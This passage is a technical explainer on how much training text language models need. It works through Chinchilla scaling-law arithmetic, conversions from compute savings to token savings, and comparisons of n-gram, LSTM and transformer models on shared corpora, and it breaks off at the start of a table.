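# Architectural changes and the amount of text language models need, from n-grams to mixture-of-experts

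## What does it mean for a language model to need less text?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It processes a passage as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at every position it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training uses a large body of text to adjust the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its predictions, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Chatbots and coding agents go through further stages of training, but this first stage, called pretraining, is the one that uses trillions of tokens of text.

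The usual measure of pretraining is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, taken over text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, the loss is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If it gave a probability of one, the loss is zero. Raising e to the loss gives the perplexity, here 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats loss and perplexity as one measurement and describes pretraining as building a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits.

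Small differences in loss matter. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, a change they called very striking. The fixed sample is essential because losses are comparable only between models that share a test set. The models must also share a vocabulary, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions on the same text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss describes only the raw pretrained model, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

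A training run uses two resources, compute and text. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). In a dense model, where every parameter takes part in processing every token, compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), the factor of 6 covers the forward pass, which makes a prediction, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The supply of text is limited by how much people have written. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* put the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper behind that estimate, *Will we run out of data?* (2022), projected that developers would be using all of it around 2028 if trends continued.

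Researchers usually report progress in training methods as a saving in compute. A method can cut compute severalfold without changing how much text a model needs, so researchers have to calculate the saving in text separately.

### The Chinchilla formula

That arithmetic starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives the loss from the resources put in. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, the larger model that the team then built on the strength of the results:

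L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor with unlimited parameters and training text, because text itself is partly unpredictable. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.4. The term with N is the loss added by a finite model, since even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal. The term with D is the loss added by finite training, since the model takes only a limited number of steps on a sample of all possible text. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss. Each doubling of N removes about 21% of the remaining parameter term, and each doubling of D removes about 18% of the remaining data term.

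For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.083, the data term is 0.163, and the predicted loss is 1.94.

These coefficients are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 usable data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the published formula fits them badly. Part of the misfit comes from rounding. The unrounded data exponent is 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest comes from a fitting procedure that stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The refit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs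 well once refitted to them, but that its predictions get worse the further a run's compute exceeds that of the runs used in the fit. Chinchilla itself has over four times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, so applying the formula to it already requires extrapolation.

The formula is still widely used in this literature. It is best for seeing which savings are possible and how they depend on each other, rather than for estimating them to two decimal places.

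### Three ways to lower the curve

A new architecture or training technique can shrink the parameter term, so that the model performs as though it were larger, or the data term, so that it performs as though it had been trained on more text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, account for both effects by replacing N and D in the Chinchilla formula with effective parameters and effective data. Each is the real count multiplied by a factor that represents better methods and, in their model, grows exponentially from year to year. If a method doubles effective data, a developer needs half the tokens for the same loss, at any scale.

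The remaining possibility is a change in an exponent, which saves proportionally more text the more a model needs. Suppose a method raised the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.29 and changed nothing else. A model that used to need 10 billion tokens would then reach the same loss with 2.2 times fewer, and one that used to need 1.4 trillion would reach it with 2.6 times fewer. A measurement error of 0.01 could therefore be mistaken for a large improvement, and an error of that size is within the standard error of 0.02 that Besiroglu and colleagues give for this exponent.

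On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, a constant multiplier shifts the whole line sideways, and a different exponent changes its slope. Researchers need experiments at more than one scale to distinguish the two. A newsletter post from Epoch AI uses this graph to explain why a gain from one experiment may not carry over to a run a thousand times larger.

### A worked example

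A change that only doubles a model's effective parameters can also reduce the amount of text it needs. Applied to Chinchilla, such a change would cut the parameter term of the loss from 0.083 to 0.066, lowering the loss by about 0.018. A developer content with the old loss could instead train the same-sized model on less text, letting the data term rise from 0.163 to 0.181. That would take 0.97 trillion tokens, about 30% fewer than Chinchilla used.

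For a model of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on 10 billion tokens, the parameter term is much larger, and the same change lowers it from 0.720 to 0.569. The data term can then rise from 0.651 to 0.802, which takes only 4.7 billion tokens, a cut of 53%.

Doubling the effective data would have halved the tokens needed in both cases, so at the smaller size a "parameter" improvement saves slightly more text than a "data" improvement of the same factor. The labels show which term of the formula a method acts on, but either kind of improvement can save parameters or text, because parameters and tokens both affect the same loss and a developer can use more of one to need less of the other. This also makes the two kinds of improvement hard to distinguish in statistical fits to published results. In the same post, Epoch AI concedes that small changes to the fitting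 set-up could move most of the estimated gain from one label to the other.

The token saving (tokens the old method needs divided by tokens the new one needs) depends on how large the parameter term is relative to the data term at the chosen point on the curve. The parameter term is about half the data term for Chinchilla and somewhat larger than the data term for the small model. This ratio also limits the saving. If a method made Chinchilla's effective parameters infinite, the parameter term would vanish, but the formula would still give 0.32 trillion tokens, a saving of 4.4. For the small model the limit is about 14. The saving is greater when developers train on far more text than usual, because the data term is then small. With 70 billion parameters and 140 trillion tokens, doubling effective parameters would cut the tokens needed by nearly 70%, though this figure is so far outside the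 fitted range that only its direction is useful.

Adding real parameters reduces the text a model needs, as adding effective ones does, but it also increases the compute per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had already found that larger models are significantly more sample-efficient, meaning they reach a given loss on less text. Doubling Chinchilla to 140 billion parameters would have cut the tokens it needed by the same 30%, but each token would have taken twice as much compute to process, so total compute would have risen by 39%.

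The doubtful coefficients affect Chinchilla's figure much more than the small model's. With the unrounded values, the cuts become 34% for Chinchilla and 56% for the small model. With the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, they are 43% and 56%. The refit changes Chinchilla's figure by almost half, mainly because it assigns a much smaller share of Chinchilla's loss to lack of data. The small model has the larger cut in every version, and a token saving still means little unless one knows the model size and the amount of text at which it holds.

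### From compute-equivalent gain to token saving

Most of the evidence on better methods is reported as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as a function of compute, so it can change with scale. A single number k is then the gain at one compute budget.

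To turn k into a token saving, start from the fact that training compute is the number of operations per token times the number of tokens. A k-fold fall in compute must therefore be the product of a fall in operations per token and a fall in tokens:

k = (old operations per token / new operations per token) × (old tokens / new tokens)

The last factor is the token saving. Everything depends on what happened to the first.

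If the model keeps its size and each token takes as many operations as before, the first factor is 1 and the token saving is k. Contests that fix the model's size and the target loss have this form. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, entrants compete to reach the target as fast as possible. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the speedrun to gauge algorithmic progress. The identity still needs care for such contests, because an entrant can also win by making each step run faster.

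If a method only reduces the compute needed to process each token, without changing what the model learns from it, the first factor is k and the token saving is 1, so the developer needs the same amount of text.

In the most common case, which lies between these, a developer trains a smaller model on less text but keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters, r = D/N, the same. Compute is then 6ND = 6D²/r, so tokens grow with the square root of compute. If compute falls by a factor of k, tokens and parameters each fall by a factor of √k. A compute-equivalent gain of 16 therefore means 16 times fewer tokens at a fixed model size and compute per token, 4 times fewer at a fixed ratio, and no fewer if only the compute per token fell.

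Doubling Chinchilla's effective parameters shows how much these readings differ for a single change. All three rows reach the same loss and use the published coefficients.

| What the developer holds fixed | Parameters | Tokens | Compute-equivalent gain | Token saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 70 billion | 0.97 trillion | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Ratio of tokens to parameters | 55 billion | 1.09 trillion | 1.64 | 1.28 |
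| Number of tokens | 35 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The choice that saves the most compute here doesn't reduce the amount of text needed. A method can also save more tokens than compute if it uses more operations per token. The 140-billion-parameter Chinchilla is an extreme case, with a token saving of 1.44 but a compute-equivalent gain of 0.72, which means it needs more compute.

The square root is a safe estimate only if the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed budget, stays constant as budgets change. For a given method, the evidence roughly supports this. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the number of tokens should double with every doubling of model size, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised putting most new compute into larger models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*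 (2025) explains the stable ratio with a derivation in which it varies with compute raised to a power that is close to zero whenever the parameter and data exponents are about equal. That power is about 0.1 with the published exponents and slightly negative with the refit. A compute-equivalent gain of 100 would then reduce the tokens needed by a factor of about 12 with the published exponents or about 9 with the refit, so the square root's estimate of 10 has a tolerable error.

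A more serious worry is that a new method may change which ratio is best. In the last row of the table, for example, the method doubles effective parameters at no extra compute, so a developer who wants to reach the old loss with the least compute should halve the model and keep all the text. Strictly, the square root applies only if the method helps parameters and data equally or the developer keeps the same ratio regardless. When a source reports only compute, the square root is a reasonable middle estimate, and 1 and k are the bounds for any method that doesn't increase the compute per token or the amount of text needed.

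The derivation does not depend on Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which few developers now follow. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio minimizes only training loss at a fixed training budget, and that a company that will run a model billions of times has good reason to train a smaller one for longer. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, puts frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, or about 2,000 tokens per parameter. The square root holds at that ratio too, provided that the old and new methods both use it. If a developer uses better methods to move from 20 towards 2,000 tokens per parameter, the compute needed per unit of performance can fall while the amount of text needed rises.

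### Reading text once and reading it again

All of this assumes that the model sees each token once. Hoffmann and colleagues state this in a footnote, explaining that their runs used fewer tokens than the corpus held, so no passage was repeated. In single-pass training, compute is the scarce resource, and the developer needs as many tokens of text as the model processes. When a model trains repeatedly on a fixed text, compute still depends on the total tokens processed, but the developer needs only enough text for one pass.

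To measure how much repeated text helps, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, or passes through the text. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced D with an effective amount of data that grows more slowly with every pass. By their fit, four passes through a text help about as much as one pass through 3.7 times as much fresh text, sixteen passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than about 16 times as much. In a direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass on 178 billion different tokens.

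That is a fourfold reduction in the text needed, with almost no increase in loss and the same architecture and compute. Its compute-equivalent gain, as defined in the previous section, is about 1. Any architecture meant to save text should be compared with this simple alternative.

The gap widens when compute is plentiful. For a single pass over 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal model has about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues got their best loss from the same text with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes, using around 7,000 times the compute. Adding more of either beyond that point raised the loss, which their formula does not capture. They conclude that models trained for one epoch learn much less from their text than they could. Single-pass training favors methods that make the most of scarce compute, so its ranking of methods may not hold when text is scarce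 instead.

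## How much more did neural networks learn than n-gram models from the same text?

Before neural networks became standard, speech recognizers and translation systems relied on n-gram models, which are essentially tables of counts. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it, so a 5-gram model uses only the previous four words. To estimate the next word's probability, it divides the number of times the full sequence occurs in the training text by the number of times its first n − 1 words occur. Training takes a single pass through the text because it only requires counting.

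### Counting, and what to do about a count of zero

In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, Goodman (2001) uses the words "party on" to illustrate the main difficulty. Suppose they occur 20 times in the training text, once before "Stan" (in "party on Stan Chen's birthday") and never before "Tuesday". Dividing the counts gives "Stan" a probability of 1 in 20, which is far too high, and "Tuesday" a probability of zero, which is too low.

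Kneser-Ney smoothing corrects both errors by subtracting a fixed discount from every count above zero and redistributing the total. With a discount of 0.75, "Stan" keeps 0.25 of its one count out of 20, or 1.25%. If 12 different words followed "party on", their discounts add up to 9 of the 20 counts, which frees 45% of the probability. The model redistributes this 45% using the shorter context "on", based on how many different words have come before each pair. If "on Tuesday" follows 300 different words, out of 15,000 distinct three-word sequences with "on" in the middle, its share is 2%. "Tuesday" then has a probability of 0.45 × 2%, or 0.9%, after a phrase it never followed in training. (The full method also discounts these second counts and passes the remainder down to single words.) Counting distinct contexts matters for a word like "Francisco", which is common but nearly always follows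 "San", so it should get little probability anywhere else.

Better smoothing alone reduces the amount of text an n-gram model needs. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) compared Kneser-Ney smoothing with the older Katz method on Google search queries. A Katz model needs about 19 billion words (interpolated from the results) to match a Kneser-Ney model trained on 10 billion, a 1.9-fold token saving.

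However, smoothing can't replace evidence, and evidence about long sequences is scarce. With a vocabulary of 793,471 words, there are about 3 × 10^29 possible five-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but ordinary writing keeps producing sequences that no earlier text contains. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) searched 360 billion tokens for the longest exact match to the words leading up to each position in new documents, and found a median match length of six tokens.

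Lengthening the context therefore stops helping quite early. Goodman found that performance levelled off at 3-grams with 100,000 words of training text. With 284 million words, going from 5-grams to 6-grams still lowered the loss by 0.02 bits per word (about 0.014 in the units used so far), but Goodman considered this gain of no practical importance. On a corpus of 0.8 billion words, *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) reports perplexities of 67.6, 64.3, 63.2 and 62.9 for Kneser-Ney models from 5-grams to 8-grams.

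### Word vectors and recurrence

An n-gram model treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gave each word a vector of 30 to 100 learned numbers and used a neural network to compute the next word's probability from the vectors of the preceding words. Words that play similar roles end up with similar vectors, which lead to similar predictions. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" therefore also makes "A dog was running in a room" more probable, along with a very large number of similar sentences that are not in the training text.

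On 800,000 words of the Brown corpus, a collection of varied English texts, a neural network whose predictions were averaged with a trigram model's scored a perplexity of 252. The best n-gram model scored 312, a difference in loss of 0.21. The best network on its own scored 268, still well below the 321 of a Kneser-Ney 5-gram. Increasing the context from two words to four helped the network but did almost nothing for the n-gram models.

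On 14 million words of news, the neural network's lead shrank to a perplexity of 109 against the n-gram model's 117, or 0.07 in loss. One explanation is that word vectors help most with word sequences missing from the training text, and a larger corpus is missing fewer of them. Goodman saw the same with word classes, which group similar words more crudely. Their benefit fell from about 0.2 bits on the smallest corpus to 0.1 on the largest. But the news network was probably also undertrained. It made only five passes through its text, which took three weeks on 40 processors, and Bengio and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting.

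Bengio's network still had a fixed window of a few words. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) removed the window in *Recurrent neural network based language model* by using a recurrent network, which keeps a vector called its state. At each word, the network computes a new state from that word and the previous state, so information can in principle persist indefinitely. They tested a Kneser-Ney 5-gram, alone and mixed with a recurrent network, on newspaper text at three corpus sizes. Comparing the two results at each size gives a token saving almost directly. The last column below comes from interpolating the 5-gram's loss against the logarithm of corpus size.

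| Training words | 5-gram alone | 5-gram and recurrent network | Token saving of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 336 | 271 | 7.5 |
| 1 million | 287 | 225 | 5.6 |
| 6.4 million | 221 | 156 | about 12, by extrapolation |

The middle row is the most reliable comparison because the mixture's perplexity of 225 on 1 million words nearly equals the 5-gram's 221 on 6.4 million. The larger saving in the last row is partly due to a larger network, which had 250 units in its state instead of 90.

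The same paper is better known for tests in which the n-gram model had more text. In speech recognition, the mixture trained on 6.4 million words got 11.7% of words wrong, while a 5-gram trained on 37 million words, about six times as much text, got 12.2% wrong. The paper's headline figure, 12% fewer errors than a model with five times the data, is a less direct comparison because the better system combined three networks with the same 37-million-word n-gram model.

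On recordings of meetings, a neural network trained on 5.4 million words had an error rate of 24.2%, compared with 25.7% for a 5-gram model trained on the same text. N-gram models that used more than 1.3 billion words, about 240 times as much text, had error rates of 24.5% and, in an extended version, 24.1%. The network's text consisted of transcripts of meetings and similar speech, while the larger set came from a variety of sources. Its greater relevance made up for much of the difference in quantity, so these results don't show that the network reduced the text needed by a factor of 240.

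### The One Billion Word Benchmark

These corpora were small even then, and many people thought neural networks would lose their advantage once n-gram models had enough data. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, released a standard corpus on which this could be tested. It contains about 0.8 billion words of news, with duplicate sentences removed and the rest shuffled. Every model trains on the same text, predicts the same 159,658 test words and uses the same vocabulary, so the perplexities are comparable. The tokens are whole words, so the losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94.

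*Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) lowered the best single-model perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0 with an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Loss | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 1.76 billion | 67.6 | 4.21 | 3 hours on 100 CPUs |
| Recurrent network with 9-gram features | 20 billion | 51.3 | 3.94 | ten passes, 10 days on 24 CPUs |
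| Smaller LSTM | 0.83 billion | 43.7 | 3.78 | 50 passes, 34 hours on 32 GPUs |
| Best LSTM | 1.04 billion | 30.0 | 3.40 | 3 weeks on 32 GPUs |

Trained on the same text, the best LSTM reached a loss 0.81 lower than the 5-gram's, with fewer parameters. Its lead was largest on rare words, where the 5-gram has the fewest examples to count, as one would expect if much of the gain comes from pooling evidence across similar words.

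The models were trained on the same text, but with different amounts of computation and different numbers of passes over the corpus. The n-gram model took 300 CPU-hours and the best LSTM about 16,000 GPU-hours. The n-gram model used a single pass. After one pass, the smaller LSTM had a perplexity of 60, only modestly better than the n-gram model's 67.6, and it needed another 49 passes to reach 43.7. Most of its advantage therefore came from repeated training on the same text.

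The fall from 51.3 to 30.0 reflects training methods as well as architecture. Jozefowicz and colleagues found that a plain recurrent network was about 5 points worse than an LSTM of comparable size. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to limit memorization, lowered one large LSTM's perplexity from 37.9 to 32.2. The training objective also affected the results. Scoring all 793,471 words at every step is too slow, so the network learns to pick out the correct word from a sample of wrong ones. Treating this as one multiple-choice question gave the 60 after a single pass. With the same network and text, treating it as a series of yes-or-no questions gave 97, far worse than the n-gram model.

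The 51.3 also can't be credited to the neural network alone, since that model took 9-gram features as an additional input. A purely recurrent network from 2015, with 4.1 billion parameters, scored 68.3, slightly worse than Kneser-Ney. A model with no neural network reached 52.9 by learning weights for n-grams and skip-grams, which are sequences with gaps. After seeing "Show Stan a good time", such a model can use "Show … a good" to predict "time" after "Show John a good". Only large, well-regularized LSTMs decisively beat counting on this benchmark.

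The test's sentences are shuffled, so context from earlier sentences is useless, which probably hides part of what a recurrent network can do. Shuffling also rules out caching, in which an n-gram model raises the probability of words used recently. Caching was among the most effective of the techniques that Goodman combined to cut perplexity by 41% against a simple trigram model on 284 million words, so count-based models can do better than a bare 5-gram on ordinary documents. The results also cover only news, and *No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) argues that news dates too quickly to be a good test of language modeling.

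### How much text would an n-gram model need to catch up?

The benchmark stops at 0.8 billion words, so an estimate beyond that has to use the rate at which n-gram models improved on other corpora. In the newspaper experiments of Mikolov and colleagues, each doubling of text between 1 million and 6.4 million words lowered the 5-gram's loss by about 0.098. On search queries, the perplexity of Chelba's Kneser-Ney 6-gram fell from 114.5 with 10 billion words to 87.9 with 100 billion, which is a drop in loss of 0.080 per doubling. The two rates are close, considering how different the corpora are.

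At these rates, the 5-gram would need 2 to 3 times as much text to match the smaller LSTM after one pass. It would need 7 to 11 times as much to match the model that scored 51.3, and 22 to 45 times as much to match the smaller LSTM after 50 passes. Matching the best LSTM would take 320 to 1,200 times as much, or about 270 billion to 1 trillion words of news.

I would trust the first of these figures to within a factor of two or so and the last hardly at all.

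The long extrapolation assumes that every doubling of the text helps as much as the one before, which can't continue forever for a model with a fixed context. With unlimited text, a 5-gram model would have the exact probability of every word after every four-word context, and its loss would stop falling. A model that uses the rest of the sentence can reach a lower loss. If the LSTM's 3.40 is below the lowest loss a 5-gram model can reach, no amount of text would let the 5-gram model match it, and the token saving has no finite value. Chelba lists as an open problem whether an n-gram model of a given order stops improving beyond some corpus size.

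Results from much larger corpora suggest that 5-grams do get close to such a limit. Liu and colleagues searched 360 billion tokens and found the four tokens of context that a 5-gram model needs for over 90% of test positions, so missing counts were no longer the main problem. But the 5-gram model still gave the correct token a probability above one half only 29% of the time.

Their own model, the ∞-gram, has no fixed context length and uses the longest match it can find. It raised the figure to 47%, and to over 75% where the match was at least 15 tokens long. Having no fixed context length removes the floor in principle, but long matches are rare, and making them common would take enormously more text. The ∞-gram also gives some words a probability of exactly zero. Its perplexity becomes infinite whenever one of them occurs, so it can't be compared with the LSTM on that measure.

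The extra text would also have to be of the right kind. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) built n-gram models from as many as 2 trillion tokens. Each doubling of news text improved translations by about 0.5 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while each doubling of general web text added about 0.15. In Chelba's experiments, a trigram model built from American search queries had a perplexity of 132 on American queries and 234 on British ones.

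### Where counting held its own

N-gram models use text inefficiently but need very little compute. Liu and colleagues indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine with 128 CPUs, or roughly 6,000 CPU-hours. The LSTM needed less text on the benchmark, but it took a great deal of computation.

Small networks could do worse than n-gram models. On 6.4 million words, a recurrent network with 60 units had a perplexity of 229 on its own, compared with 221 for the 5-gram. A network could also fall behind if it stayed the same size while the text grew. On 10 billion words of search queries, Chelba's recurrent network had a perplexity of 111.1, compared with 114.5 for the Kneser-Ney model. On 100 billion words, the network's perplexity was 101.0 and the Kneser-Ney model's was 87.9. The network had 4.1 billion parameters both times, whereas the n-gram model had grown from 4.1 billion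 to 24.5 billion. In terms of the Chinchilla formula, the parameter term now limited the network, so more text could do little to improve it. Queries also suit n-grams unusually well. For a related model built from 230 billion words, 77% of five-word test sequences had already occurred in the training text.

N-gram counts stayed useful longest as a supplement to neural networks. Adding a Kneser-Ney 5-gram to an ensemble of ten LSTMs lowered the ensemble's perplexity from 26.1 to 25.1, although the 5-gram alone scored 67.6. Liu and colleagues found that the ∞-gram still helped far larger transformers. Mixing it with Llama-2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, lowered perplexity from 4.65 to 4.20, though part of that gain may come from text that Llama-2 was not trained on. GPT-J, with 6.7 billion parameters, gives clearer evidence because it was trained on the same text that the ∞-gram searched.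 Its perplexity fell from 6.51 to 5.85, so the network had failed to learn some useful information from its training text. The benefit in prediction did not extend to generating text, where the ∞-gram sometimes supplied irrelevant words that derailed the passage.

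## How much less text does a transformer need than an LSTM?

The transformer appeared in 2017 and soon replaced the LSTM in nearly all large language models. In most experiments that train both on the same text, the LSTM would need about 1.3 to 3 times as many tokens to match the transformer. This saving is small compared with the LSTM's saving over n-grams. Whether it grows with scale is less certain, but one experiment suggests that it does, and that it had reached a factor of about 9 at the compute budgets of 2017.

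### How an LSTM stores the past

An LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is a recurrent network whose state consists of two vectors of fixed length: a cell state c, which serves as the long-term store, and an output h, from which the network predicts the next token. At each step it combines the new token's vector with the previous output to compute some candidate content g and three gates, f, i and o. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each entry in the cell. The update is then

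new c = f × old c + i × g

new h = o × tanh(new c)

with the multiplication done entry by entry. Where the forget gate f is near 1, the old entry survives, and where it is near 0 the network erases it. The input gate i sets how much new content enters the cell. The output gate o sets how much of the cell affects the next prediction, after the tanh function has squeezed each entry to between −1 and 1.

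*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". To predict "are" instead of "is", an LSTM has to record in its cell that "keys" is plural and keep that information through "to the cabinet", although "cabinet" is singular. It must store the information at "keys", before any later word shows whether it will matter. During training, the correction for an error at the verb has to pass back through every step between the verb and "keys", and it can fade along the way.

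An LSTM's memory is the same size however long the passage is. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, used LSTMs with two layers of 1,024 units. Each layer has a hidden state and a cell state, so the network stores what it keeps of a passage in 4,096 numbers, whether the passage has ten words or a thousand.

### How attention uses every earlier token

A transformer keeps a separate record for each token. Irie, Zeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers*, write the mechanism in a way that makes it easy to compare with a recurrent network. In each layer, the model multiplies the current token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It adds the key and value to a list that already holds those of all earlier tokens. It then compares the query with every key on the list and gives position j a weight proportional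 to

exp(q · k(j) / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the weights add up to 1. The layer averages the values using these weights, adds the result to the token's own vector, and passes it through a small network that treats each position separately. Several such comparisons, called heads, run side by side in every layer.

In the example, the model predicts the verb from the position of "cabinet". If the query at that position matches the key vectors of subject nouns, most of the attention weight goes to "keys", and its value vector supplies the plural. The model doesn't have to carry this information through the words in between, and in training the correction reaches "keys" in one step, however far back it is. A match learned at one distance can also help at others, which is a plausible reason a transformer would need fewer examples.

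This takes far more memory. Jumelet's transformers have eight layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so each token adds 12,288 numbers to the list. After 100 tokens, the list is 300 times as large as the LSTM's state. Because the list keeps growing, developers have to limit the context, and Irie and colleagues remark that this limit makes a transformer basically an n-gram model with an n of about 512. Unlike a table of n-gram counts, a transformer does not need an exact match. Irie and colleagues also found that the first layer of a 24-layer transformer learned to extract n-gram features when its input included each token's position.

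Attention also lets a transformer process all positions of a passage at once during training, whereas an LSTM must finish one token before starting the next. This parallel processing makes training faster but doesn't reduce the amount of text the model needs.

### What the two learn from the same text

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on WebText2, a collection of 23 billion tokens from web pages, with contexts of 1,024 tokens. With equal numbers of parameters (not counting those that store the vocabulary), LSTMs predicted tokens early in the context as well as transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens. This is expected, since an LSTM's fixed-size memory is hardly a handicap until there is a lot to remember. Among transformers, larger models' predictions improved faster over the context.

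So the size of the lead should depend on how much context the models get in a test. Irie and colleagues gave them very little, scoring each sentence on its own, and sentences averaged about 20 words. They trained the models on LibriSpeech, 810 million words of text that accompany a speech recognition corpus. A 4-gram model had a perplexity of 151.8, the best LSTM 63.2 and the best transformer 56.3. The LSTM's loss was 0.88 lower than the 4-gram model's, and the transformer's was only another 0.12 lower. The transformer had only 431 million parameters, against the LSTM's 1,048 million, and it was still improving when training stopped after three passes through the text. In speech recognition the difference was slight, with 5.6% of words wrong on the harder recordings for the transformer and 5.9% for the LSTM.

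The One Billion Word Benchmark also consists of isolated sentences. In *Mesh-TensorFlow*, Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues (2018) trained transformers of seven sizes on it for ten passes each. The transformer with 1.28 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 25.1, compared with 30.0 for the best LSTM, which had 1.04 billion. The comparison is slightly inexact because the transformer's figure is for the benchmark's development text and the LSTM's is for its test text. By interpolation, a transformer would match the LSTM with about 0.3 billion parameters. Making transformers larger soon stopped helping because the amount of text had become the limit. Going from 2.48 to 4.9 billion parameters lowered the perplexity only from 24.1 to 24.0, whereas the same step still brought a clear gain on more than 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

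Jumelet's comparison matches model size most closely, with 68.0 million parameters in the LSTMs and 67.1 million in the transformers. All the models trained for 40 passes on about 80% of an 83-million-token sample of English Wikipedia, and Jumelet kept the version of each that did best on separate validation text. The transformers had an average perplexity of 47.1 and the LSTMs 53.6, across 16 variants of the corpus and five random starts for each. The transformers had lower perplexity on every variant.

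None of these experiments varied the amount of text to find where the transformer would match the LSTM, so the token saving has to be estimated from their losses. Kaplan and colleagues trained one large transformer on subsets of WebText2, stopping when the test loss stopped falling, and found that the loss was proportional to 1 / D^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens. Cutting the text by a factor s therefore multiplies the loss by s^0.095. They expected a change of vocabulary to rescale the whole loss without changing the exponent. The estimated token saving is the ratio of the LSTM's loss to the transformer's, raised to the power 1/0.095 (about 10.5).

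| Training text | LSTM perplexity | Transformer perplexity | Gap in loss | Calculated token saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, 810 million words | 63.2 | 56.3 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| One Billion Word, 0.8 billion words | 30.0 | 25.1 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Wikipedia, about 66 million tokens | 53.6 | 47.1 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

These savings are rough calculations. The exponent comes from one large transformer trained on one kind of text. A smaller transformer improves less with extra text, so its training text could be cut further before its loss rose to the LSTM's, and its true saving would be larger. For LibriSpeech, the data term of the Chinchilla formula also gives 1.3.

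### Ten to a hundred million words

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained a Kneser-Ney 5-gram, an LSTM and a transformer on each of several smaller corpora. The poverty of the stimulus argument holds that children hear too little language to learn its grammar without innate knowledge, so they needed models trained on roughly what a child hears. They built corpora of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, mostly transcribed speech at the three smaller sizes, and matching ones from Wikipedia. The comparison is fairer than most because they tuned the LSTM separately for every corpus and used a smaller transformer for the 10-million-word ones.

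| Training text | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer | Calculated token saving over the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
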